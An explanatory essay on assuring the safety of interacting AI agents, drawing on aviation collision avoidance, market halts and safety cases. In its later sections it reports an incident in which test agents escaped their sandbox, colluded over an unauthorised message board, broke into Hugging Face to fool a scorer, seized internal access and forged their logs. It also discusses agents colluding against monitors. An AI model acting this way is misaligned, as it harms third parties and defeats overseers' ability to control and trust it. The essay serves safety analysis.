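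The first layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's rules before the robot has observed anything. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours. The second layer checks whether the robot is approved to operate in current conditions, and would block a visit to a room where staff are carrying out a clinical procedure. The third controls the robot's movements, stopping it if a resident steps into the corridor. Each layer after the first assumes what the previous layer guarantees.

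The point about timing is sound, and it explains why a filter that only reads an agent's plan cannot make the agent safe. The claim that at least three layers are needed is weaker. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that one component could make all three checks in turn, but they count it as three layers with hidden boundaries, so the claim is partly true by definition.

The paper's numbers are illustrative, and it includes no experiments. If the layers succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, the sum rule guarantees that all three succeed in at least 77% of episodes. If the earlier layers remove plans that would have caused trouble later, the figure might reach 86%, which would still leave about one episode in seven unsafe.

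One of the paper's formulas is also wrong. It is meant to improve on the 77% minimum by using the rate at which pairs of layers fail together, and it gives 83.0%. But it in effect counts an episode as safe when all three layers fail, so the result is not a minimum. The paper's exact calculation from the same inputs gives 82.6%. The difference is small here, but it would grow if the layers shared a model that often made all three fail together. Bensalem and colleagues warn that the formula can give a better figure even as shared failures and the real risk increase.

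A company would have to remeasure the success rates whenever it changed the model. The proposal also covers only one agent at a time. Bensalem and colleagues say that extending it to several agents is the most important unfinished work, since one agent can mislead another without sending any openly malicious instruction. They suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction back to a verified person. This would stop an impostor, but not a mistake by an agent authorized to give instructions.

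### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Airliners already carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and advises them how to avoid a collision. It works between aircraft of different makers and airlines that have not planned their encounter. The United States has required it on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats since 30 December 1993, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009).

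The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes how TCAS works. The TCAS unit on each aircraft sends radio signals to other aircraft's transponders and uses the replies to work out their distance, altitude and closing speed. It then estimates the time until the aircraft are closest. For example, two aircraft 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots are 35 seconds from their closest point. Above 20,000 feet, the unit warns the crew of traffic 48 seconds before that point and advises a manoeuvre at 35 seconds.

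A unit chooses its manoeuvre by comparing the separation it could expect from a climb and from a descent. It sends its choice to the other unit, which then has to choose the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses determines which one changes. The units don't need to negotiate, and no ground controller takes part.

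The pilots must start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. In the remaining 30 seconds, each aircraft's height changes by up to 750 feet, so two aircraft that start at the same height can end up about 1,500 feet apart if one climbs and the other descends. If only one responds, they end up about half that distance apart. If both go the same way, they may gain no separation.

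The guarantee therefore depends heavily on what both crews do. The *ACAS Safety Letter* from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, estimates that collision risk falls by a factor of 25 when both aircraft have the system and both crews follow its instructions.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had working collision-avoidance units (TCAS). One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic in the area from two workstations, and he noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

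Seven seconds later, the two TCAS units coordinated correctly, with the Tupolev's advising a climb and the Boeing's a descent. The Boeing's pilot began to descend. On the Tupolev, a copilot pointed out that TCAS advised a climb, but another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction to descend. Both aircraft kept descending and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

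*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, lists several other safeguards that failed. Maintenance had switched off the visual conflict warning on the Zurich controller's screen, and nobody noticed the audible warning. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his own system but could not reach Zurich by telephone. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but the Zurich controller did not take in the message, and TCAS had no automatic link to send him its advisories.

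According to the FAA's account, each crew followed the procedures it had learned. The Tupolev's manual gave air traffic control priority, while the Boeing's operator trained its crews to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, which readers could take to mean that the controller's instructions had priority.

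In contract terms, the two machines' guarantees were compatible, but the two crews' were not. The Boeing's manoeuvre was safe only if the Tupolev's crew followed their advisory, and the Tupolev's manual did not guarantee that they would. Checking each aircraft against its own manual would not have revealed the conflict. Humans with incompatible instructions caused this conflict, but agents from different companies could reproduce it if one prioritised its owner's orders and the other prioritised a shared safety protocol.

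The same conflict had already arisen in January 2001, when a Japanese controller told a Boeing 747 to descend just before its TCAS advised a climb. The crew followed the controller while the other aircraft descended on its own advisory. The pilots saw each other and avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators did not publish their recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets shared aviation rules, until a few weeks after Überlingen.

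### What aviation changed, and what pilots do now

BFU asked ICAO in October 2002 to require pilots to follow TCAS advisories even when a controller gave a contrary instruction. ICAO adopted clearer rules in March 2003, effective that November, with an emphasis on following the advisories and never manoeuvring in the opposite direction. BFU also recommended uniform training and an automatic link to show controllers the advisories.

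Engineers also changed the software. TCAS could already reverse its advice during an encounter, but EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) explains that the version in use at Überlingen would not do so if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude, as they did when both descended together. Version 7.1, published in 2008, can reverse its advice in more of these cases. It also replaced an advisory to "adjust vertical speed", which some pilots had followed in the wrong direction, with an instruction to level off. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists version 7.1 and a newer system, ACAS Xa/Xo, as the only ones that meet Europe's requirement.

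Pilots still often break their side of the contract. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), cites a year of European radar data in which crews followed only 38% of advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. Airbus cites a EUROCONTROL finding that crews failed to follow more than 40% correctly. Both failure rates are hundreds of times the 0.1% breach rate in the example of 50 agents. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), who studied radar recordings for EUROCONTROL, also found that some aircraft fly daily with TCAS out of service or set to give warnings without recommending manoeuvres.

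Collisions remain rare because TCAS is the last of several layers, and many of the aircraft that receive advisories would have missed each other anyway. Airbus now offers a function that helps crews fly the advised manoeuvre and another that reduces the number of advisories. People need help to keep their part of a contract, even when the rule is clear and they have a strong interest in following it. Makers of agents should therefore measure how often human supervisors follow a protocol before relying on those supervisors in a safety calculation.

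### Which of aviation's conditions agents can meet

Collision avoidance works between strangers because of conditions that are only partly present among AI agents.

| Condition | Collision avoidance | Federated setting | Open setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory protocol | Regulators require compatible equipment | A contract or platform can require one | Each owner decides whether to adopt one |
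| Few possible actions | Climb, descend or limit vertical speed | Possible for orders and payments on fixed forms, but not for free negotiation | Agents can write anything and may find new tools |
| Known participants | Each transponder has its own address | Members can register their agents, though others cannot inspect them | One owner can create many identities |
| Authority over the space | States control their airspace under shared rules | The contract or platform can suspend a member | Nobody can set rules for every agent or stop them all |

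A federated setting can come close to the conditions in aviation if its members restrict what the agents do. The three delivery companies could agree on a small set of messages and a rule for which one takes priority. Letting their agents negotiate freely in English would remove the condition that makes the aviation protocol easy to check.

Open settings fail on every row, although some parts are improving. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for agents, had over 1.5 million registered agents, but that researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners. In January 2026, however, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets shops and banks recognise when an agent is making a payment. Agents can therefore be identified at particular points, even if nobody can require identification everywhere.

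In aviation, both crews want to avoid the collision, which is another advantage not listed in the table. Sellers' agents can gain by misleading a buyer or keeping prices high together, so a protocol for them has to work even when a participant would profit from breaking it.

TCAS offers one idea for dealing with agents that have not adopted a shared protocol. If the other aircraft has only a basic transponder that reports its altitude, TCAS can still advise its own crew to move away. This protection is weaker, but it does not require the other aircraft to cooperate. An agent in an open setting could likewise choose actions that remain safe if the counterparty does nothing helpful, such as withholding payment until the goods arrive.

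### Trading halts and checks on orders

Financial exchanges have long experience with programs whose owners compete. They can limit a trading program without understanding it. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in November 2010 has required brokers since July 2011 to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes in price or size. These checks resemble a contract that a separate program enforces at the boundary, whatever the trading program does.

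Checks on orders have to be complete. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The regulator found Knight's controls inadequate. Even good checks on each order cannot prevent a crash caused by many individually acceptable orders, as happened in 2010, so exchanges also monitor the whole market.

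In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halt occurred four times in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and trading resumed each time. After the Flash Crash, regulators added shorter pauses for individual shares.

Trading halts can also cause problems. China introduced a market-wide halt rule in January 2016 and suspended it within a week. Trading had stopped early on two of the first four days, and many observers thought investors rushed to sell before the next halt. On one day in August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times. Many of these securities were funds that hold baskets of shares, and the pauses made it harder for traders to bring the funds' prices back into line with the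 prices of the shares.

Agent platforms could copy both measures. Reid and colleagues suggest delaying transactions before they take effect and pausing automatically when a platform detects that many agents are acting alike. They also suggest keeping the thresholds for shared resources secret so that agents cannot exploit them. Secrecy would help against deliberate gaming and might reduce the rush seen in China, but honest participants would find it harder to plan for a pause. A platform that coordinates hospital deliveries would also have to keep essential deliveries running during a pause.

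### Robot swarms and drone traffic

Researchers who study robot swarms have tried to assure the group's behaviour directly. A swarm consists of many simple robots that follow local rules, and its useful behaviour comes from their interaction. AERoS, a process that British researchers published in 2023, adapts a method for assuring machine learning. Developers using AERoS define the swarm's task and environment, derive safety requirements for the group, design the robots' rules to produce the desired behaviour, and check that behaviour before and after deployment.

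AERoS applies its process to a robot swarm that runs a public cloakroom. This case study shows how to organise the evidence, but it is not a record of safe service. The developers also chose every robot and its rules, so AERoS would suit a fleet under one company better than a street where several companies' robots meet.

*Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses language models to control drones for firefighting, rescue and site inspection. One agent divides an operator's spoken or written command into tasks. Others handle schedules, maps and movement, and another summarises the result. Ordinary software does the calculations, and the operator must approve each movement before the drones carry it out.

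The team has demonstrated the prototype with real ground vehicles and drones, but it reports no failure rates, and all the vehicles belong to one operator. Approval before every movement is hard to keep up as a fleet grows. Merritt and colleagues also note that strong alerts can draw an operator's attention away from the wider scene.

Drone traffic management is closer to the case of agents from separate makers. Operators send their planned routes and times to shared software and change any plan that conflicts with another. In effect, each operator promises to stay within its declared airspace, and the others plan around it. In July 2024, the FAA authorised delivery companies to fly in shared airspace near Dallas using such a system, which the industry runs under the agency's oversight. Competitors are using the system in real operations, but there are few operators and the set of actions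 is narrow. The example therefore supports using contracts in federated settings much more than in open ones.

### Who could assure the whole

Somebody has to check that the contracts fit together, but no single maker can. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap. A maker can test its agent against copies of itself or imitations of other makers' agents, but the results depend on its guesses about how the other makers' agents work.

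A platform is often the best candidate where one exists. Because it controls entry, it can require members to take part in joint tests in a shared environment, and it can define important terms and suspend agents that misbehave. It can also see patterns that no member can, such as many agents raising their prices together. But a platform that earns a fee on each sale has a reason to admit too many agents and halt them too late. Any platform also sees only its own part of a market.

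A protocol body, such as a standards committee, can write the shared rules and test products against them, but it usually cannot observe the running system or stop it. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates for secure websites and helped make them almost universal. No comparable issuer exists for agents, and they find no body with both the standing and the money to create one.

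A public authority can compel unwilling people to join, and can order a halt across several platforms if the law allows it. Reid and colleagues find no current arrangement for such a halt and no clear legal protection for an operator that triggers one. An authority would also depend on platforms for data, and agents can easily deal with counterparties in another country.

In aviation, standards bodies specify the equipment, states agree on common rules through ICAO, and national regulators enforce them. A similar division could work for agents. Whoever controls entry to the shared environment would be responsible for assuring the system as a whole, and a public authority would check its work. For the delivery agents, the three companies could appoint one of themselves or an outside operator to this role. The appointee could then apply for approval of the group, which nobody could do before.

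Nobody controls which agents enter the open web, but agents have to go through controlled services to move money, draw electricity or fly a drone. Banks, grid operators and aviation authorities could set conditions for using those services. This would leave most conversations between agents without any assurance, but it would cover many of the actions through which they could do serious harm.

### Institutions that govern agents

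In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose designing institutions for groups of agents. They argue that training cannot guarantee good behaviour, because an agent may learn goals its developer did not intend, and agents that behave well alone may collude when they interact. Their "governance graph" formally describes who may act, what others can observe, which actions bring rewards or penalties, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. The aim is to make obeying the rules the best choice for each agent.

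Penalties imposed by an institution address a weakness of assume-guarantee contracts, which describe what follows if agents keep their promises but give them no reason to do so. Penalties could help where agents' owners have rival interests, as with pricing agents. They work less well for a rare catastrophe, which no later fine can reverse, or for an agent that breaks a rule because it has misunderstood a message. It is also unclear how a penalty would affect an agent that is not trying to maximise anything the institution can take away, unless its owner pays and then changes the agent.

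*Institutional AI* sets out the theory, and a companion paper by Pierucci and colleagues applies it to collusion in a simulated market. Exchanges provide evidence from a much longer period that monitoring and sanctions can govern competing programs, but they also have registered members, standard orders and the legal power to exclude people. Someone must still have the authority to use the powers that a governance graph describes.

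## The safety case, and keeping it true after release

A grid operator or payment service that sets conditions for agents needs a way to judge whether a particular group meets them. Hazard analyses, test results and contracts between agents each cover part of the risk. In many industries, the applicant combines these in a safety case and submits it to the approving authority.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

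A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the pharmacy will run out of medicine no more than once in a million orders". Evidence is what the applicant has observed or calculated, including test results, service records and proofs. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports a set of smaller claims, and why those together establish the main one. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail, such as a test result that came from an older version of the software, or two safeguards that depend on the same sensor.

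Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they have since developed a stricter form called Assurance 2.0. It requires the smaller claims to guarantee the larger claim they support, so the people writing the case must state any gap in the reasoning as a further claim. They must also refute each doubt about the case, called a defeater, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that a reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer.

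Assurance 2.0 also separates what engineers measured from what they want to conclude. For example, engineers may have measured no mistakes by the agents in 30,000 simulated deliveries. They can conclude from this that the agents will rarely make mistakes at the hospital only if they can explain why the simulation is enough like the hospital. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI evaluation still lacks theories that would justify this step.

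### A safety case for the delivery agents

Suppose the hospital, the wholesaler and the courier apply for approval of their three agents. Their main claim is that the agents can supply the hospital with acceptable risk to patients, as long as the agents stay within their declared operational domain. Five smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater and reply |
|---|---|---|
| The companies have found the main ways a delivery could harm a patient | An STPA by the companies and another by outside analysts | Both teams may have missed something; the companies accept this as a remaining risk |
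| If every agent keeps its time limit, the pharmacy does not run out | The hospital's agent orders at 20 hours' supply, and delivery takes at most 14 hours | A major accident could double the rate of use; the run-time monitor would call an emergency van |
| If an agent breaks its limit, the monitor and the fallback keep medicine arriving | 30,000 simulated cases of low stock without a failure | The agents and the monitor may use the same wrong stock count; the monitor gets its own scale under the shelf |
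| No spoiled medicine reaches a patient | Tests of the software that blocks any box without a full temperature record | A pharmacist may release a bad box by mistake; a second pharmacist must agree |
| The agents do not get around the safeguards, alone or together | No such behaviour in the simulated deliveries | The agents may behave differently in service; the companies have no good reply |

Current evidence cannot support the claim that the agents do not get around the safeguards. Nobody knows which situations would lead these agents to cooperate against a monitor, so trials in which they did not do so do not show how often they would. The companies cannot rely on the agents' training either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that developers do not currently train language-model agents for strategic interaction with competing or hostile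 agents. It adds that researchers have made progress on cooperation in other kinds of multi-agent systems but have not yet applied those techniques to the most advanced AI.

The companies can't just delete the claim, because an agent that could switch off the monitor would undermine most of the other claims. They could replace it with a narrower claim that the agents have no means of altering the monitor, the fallback or the temperature software. Engineers can check that by inspecting permissions and trying to break in. Bloomfield and Rushby consider arguments from design stronger than arguments from probability. For example, the fact that a civil reactor's core does not contain enough fissile material to explode like a nuclear bomb is more convincing than a calculation that such an explosion is very unlikely.

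The narrower claim still leaves out harm agents can do with their existing permissions, for example by reporting that a delivery arrived when it didn't. It also depends on the barrier between the agents and the safeguards holding. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got through a barrier that the company had tested.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's four questions

Bloomfield and Rushby presented their paper in November 2024 at a conference on AI safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies explain how they will handle severe risks. They organised it around four questions that engineers ask about any critical system.

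They begin by defining the system. They worry that AI companies define it too narrowly, as the model or the algorithm, and leave out the people who use it and the infrastructure that delivers it. For the delivery agents, the system would include the pharmacists and whoever can update the wholesaler's model overnight.

How good the system has to be is partly a political question, because it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the safety regulator to publish how it decides which risks are tolerable. People may also judge the same harm differently depending on its cause. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that deaths caused by self-driving vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. They worry that AI frameworks focus on extreme misuse and neglect minor harms that become serious when repeated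 at vast scale.

Bloomfield and Rushby then argue that developers cannot turn an everyday product into a critical one by trying harder, because very low failure rates need different methods. The frameworks they examined relied on weak methods such as red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, and dealt with problems by adjusting the model. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse, and would prefer separate guards and several layers of defence.

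An assessor has to judge both how safe the system is and how likely that judgement is to be right. Someone who is 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty, which may be acceptable for a home fridge but not for a reactor. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much harm a wrong approval would do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover from it. The hospital could reduce that harm by first letting the agents handle only medicines of which it holds three days' supply.

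AI companies have expanded their frameworks since 2024, but some of these concerns remain. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions. It also found that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

### What developers and institutes have published

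*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) reports that safety cases now appear in the policies of leading AI developers and in international research plans. Most published examples are self-described sketches, which show how an argument might go without applying it to a system in use. Feakins draws on them to build a case study about a model that might hide its real aims and could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

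In 2024, Anthropic published three safety case sketches for models more dangerous than those it had then. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that Anthropic's policy also promised an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. The company has since revised that policy. Anthropic and OpenAI have also described their safeguards against misuse in biology and given evidence that the safeguards work. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* calls that evidence decent but short of a full safety case.

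Britain's AI Security Institute has helped write several safety case templates and sketches. A 2024 template argues that a model is safe because it cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Developers can no longer use that argument for their strongest models. A 2025 sketch, written with Redwood Research, assumes that a company's own agent might try to leak confidential data. Its evidence comes from a red team that builds agents to leak data and measures how often the safeguards stop them.

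None of these documents presents a safety case for a group of agents from different makers. The Redwood approach could be extended to such a group, since a red team could control several agents at once and have them cooperate against a monitor. The companies in the hospital example could use this kind of test to support their claim about the safeguards, but the test would cover only the tactics the red team thought of.

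Even in industries with long experience of safety cases, Verma and Williams (2025) found only a few attempts to apply them to AI. The two they cite in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* concern hypothetical systems. They expect nuclear applications' need for certainty to be a problem for traditional safety cases.

### The Nimrod safety case

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them know in advance what they want to conclude. Someone who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop when there is enough to complete the document.

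On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had escaped, probably during the refuelling, and ignited on a very hot air duct. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, but it missed this danger.

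The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

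A similar failing preceded the Fukushima accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance, which let serious problems persist while companies followed formal procedures. AI companies have a further reason to overlook problems, because a competitor may release its model first.

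### Independent challenge and the search for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby, who support safety cases, name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance and propose several ways to counter them. Authors can start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it, one defeater at a time. A separate team can write a counter-case, its best argument against approval.

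They also ask whether evidence would look the same if the claim were false. The Nimrod's 30 years of service fail this check, because a rare danger could easily go that long without causing a fire. A clean test result also fails it if the agents can tell when they are being tested. The evidence is stronger if a red team makes the agents attack the monitor and every attack fails, because a weak monitor would probably have let some through.

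Independent challenge helps only if the challenger properly checks the safety case. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it approved the safety case without doing so. For the delivery agents, the approving authority could choose the challenger, let it run its own tests, and publish its objections alongside the companies' replies. A challenger who is paid by the applicant and sees only the finished document has little reason to find fault and lacks the means to do it.

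Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and understandable to the people operating the system. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong.

### When a change reopens the evidence

A safety case describes a system at one moment. When engineers change approved aircraft software, they work out which requirements, code and tests the change affects, and redo that part of the evidence. Suppose they change the altitude-hold function so that the autopilot disconnects when its two altitude readings differ by 80 feet instead of 100. They must revise the requirements and a line of code, test differences of 79 and 81 feet, and check that the new limit doesn't make the autopilot disconnect too often. Evidence about unrelated functions remains valid.

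Engineers can limit the work in this way because the software is traceable, unlike a language model. If the courier's agent gets a new model, every earlier test of its behaviour is in doubt, even for tasks the old model did perfectly. The evidence about the monitor's code and the arithmetic about delivery times would still hold. Companies that expect frequent model changes therefore have good reason to base as much of the safety case as possible on ordinary software.

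If each of the three delivery agents has a model, a set of instructions and a set of tools, and each of these nine parts changes once a month, the system changes about twice a week. At 400 deliveries a day, a whole week without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 930. If the count of failure-free deliveries restarts with every change, the live record will never show much more than that.

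Configuration control means recording exactly which version of each part is in use, linking the evidence to those versions, and allowing no change without approval. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it a minimum requirement for trusting any system. An operator of AI agents would have to record the model, its instructions, its tools and its stored memory. The operator would also need a supplier that gives notice of updates and keeps the old model available during retesting. EASA's proposed ban on learning in service would prevent unapproved changes from learning, but would not prevent a supplier from updating the model without notice.

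Aviation separates major changes from minor ones, and agent operators will want to do the same. But agents are very sensitive to wording, so operators should be careful about calling any change to an agent's instructions minor. A sensible compromise might be to run a short set of tests after every change, and the full set after a change of model or any surprising result.

Partners are harder to control. The three companies could agree in their contract to give two weeks' notice before changing an agent, so that the others have time to test their own agents with it. In an open setting, nobody would give notice, so an agent's safety case should assume that any partner may have changed since yesterday.

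Changes that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which the company wrote after its agents broke into another firm's systems, warns that seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can open security gaps. OpenAI now plans to have its own models attack its defences continuously to find such gaps before anyone else does.

### Monitoring and confidential reports

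Operators also need to check whether the safety case was right in the first place, which they can do by choosing something to measure for each important assumption. Suppose the delivery companies assumed that the monitor would call an emergency van for 10 orders in every 1,000. If it calls one for 30, the assumption is wrong, even if every patient got their medicine. The safety case should state in advance the number at which the companies will stop and investigate, and who has the authority to stop the agents.

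Staff notice some problems that never appear in the measurements. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation on behalf of the FAA. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe errors and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally does not penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, though this protection excludes crimes and accidents.

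A similar system for agents would need a host that neither employs nor punishes the people who report. Developers' staff could describe an agent that worked around a restriction, and a pharmacist could report one that gave a false delivery time. Operators would have to promise not to retaliate, and keep the logs so that someone could follow up the report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

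An independent body investigates serious aircraft accidents. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which neither makes aviation rules nor certifies aircraft. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The NTSB can demand records, question witnesses and test wreckage. It has no such powers over AI companies, so when OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI decided how much outsiders could investigate.

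### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. Many tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

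About 1,200 agents found and used an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents divided up the work, gave one another assignments, and persuaded some agents to risk failing their own tasks to gain information for the group.

Most of this effort went into cheating. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for a way to deceive it. Some gained access to the internet and searched Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, for clues about the scorer. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, running commands on 41 of its servers and downloading four private collections of code. The scorer did not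 check how the strings were obtained, so none of this could have improved the agents' scores.

OpenAI and METR traced the great majority of the activity to an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model running without its usual safeguards, accounted for about 5% of the agents. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, while others had doubts but continued. One agent paused because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as authorisation.

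Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. By then its agents had also gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. It says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared service. They repaired the service, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response had not understood why the agents' communication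 mattered.

A safety case for these tests would have had to include the claim that the agents could not reach one another or the internet. The observations in May had already shown that claim to be false. Anyone responsible for updating the case would then have had to justify continuing the tests, whereas OpenAI's staff were deciding whether there was enough reason to stop. The company has since partly reversed the burden of proof. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

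### What the investigators could see

OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days at its offices between 29 July and 16 August and published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. They took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

| | METR and Redwood Research | NTSB after an aircraft accident |
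|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven agreed questions, with dates set by OpenAI | The investigators decide, and can go back years |
| Start | Nine days after OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in | Usually within a day; the operator must preserve the evidence |
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts and the message board's contents, supplied by OpenAI | Power to demand records from every company involved |
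| Witnesses | Nine researchers who agreed to talk | Power to summon witnesses, including managers |
| Failed equipment | No access to the main model | Custody of the wreckage, and tests on it |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The NTSB decides, within legal limits on trade secrets |

The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and how well the company responded. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) also lists the earlier message boards and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems as out of scope. The outside investigators therefore did not examine the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. An accident investigator would probably have started with that decision, by asking the staff on call what they knew about the events in May.

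No one outside OpenAI has confirmed its account of its safeguards either. OpenAI had programs that monitor models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so good results on the same events are weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next one. A statutory investigator could have tested them on cases that OpenAI had not seen.

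Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so METR had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and sometimes described the attackers' actions too charitably. For example, when an attacker submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a misleading description, the agent analysing the incident did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies, but is not confident it would have detected them.

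Readers of the report disagreed about how independent it was. One commenter on the version posted to the discussion site LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued against calling it independent because OpenAI controlled access and publication, and asked for "NTSB-level access". Another noted that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data. METR found OpenAI's staff forthcoming and states that the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that, while drafting, it considered whether criticism might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, a concern that an investigator with a legal right to enter would not have.

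The voluntary approach was faster. METR published within a month of starting, while the NTSB often takes more than a year. In that time, an AI company may replace its model several times. A public investigator for AI would need to publish early findings, as the NTSB already does, and have its own staff and analysis tools that do not depend on the company under investigation.

Investigators would also need trustworthy records. Airliners carry flight recorders built to survive a crash, and pilots cannot rewrite the data afterwards. OpenAI's agents tried hard to falsify their own logs. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The forgeries it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out better ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by then agents had gained enough access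 to alter its contents. To give investigators the equivalent of a flight recorder, operators would have to send a copy of every action, as it happens, to a separate system that the agents cannot reach.

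## Should the standards be compulsory?

OpenAI chose to let outsiders investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and it could have refused. Outside industries such as aviation, an AI developer also mostly decides for itself whether to analyse hazards, install independent monitors or write a safety case. The argument for taking that choice away has four premises:

1. Some multi-agent systems can cause losses on the scale that put aviation and nuclear power under strict regulation.
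2. Whoever builds such a system should have to show that its risk is acceptable before anyone uses it.
3. The methods of safety engineering can show this, or at least improve on what developers do now.
4. The gain is worth the cost.

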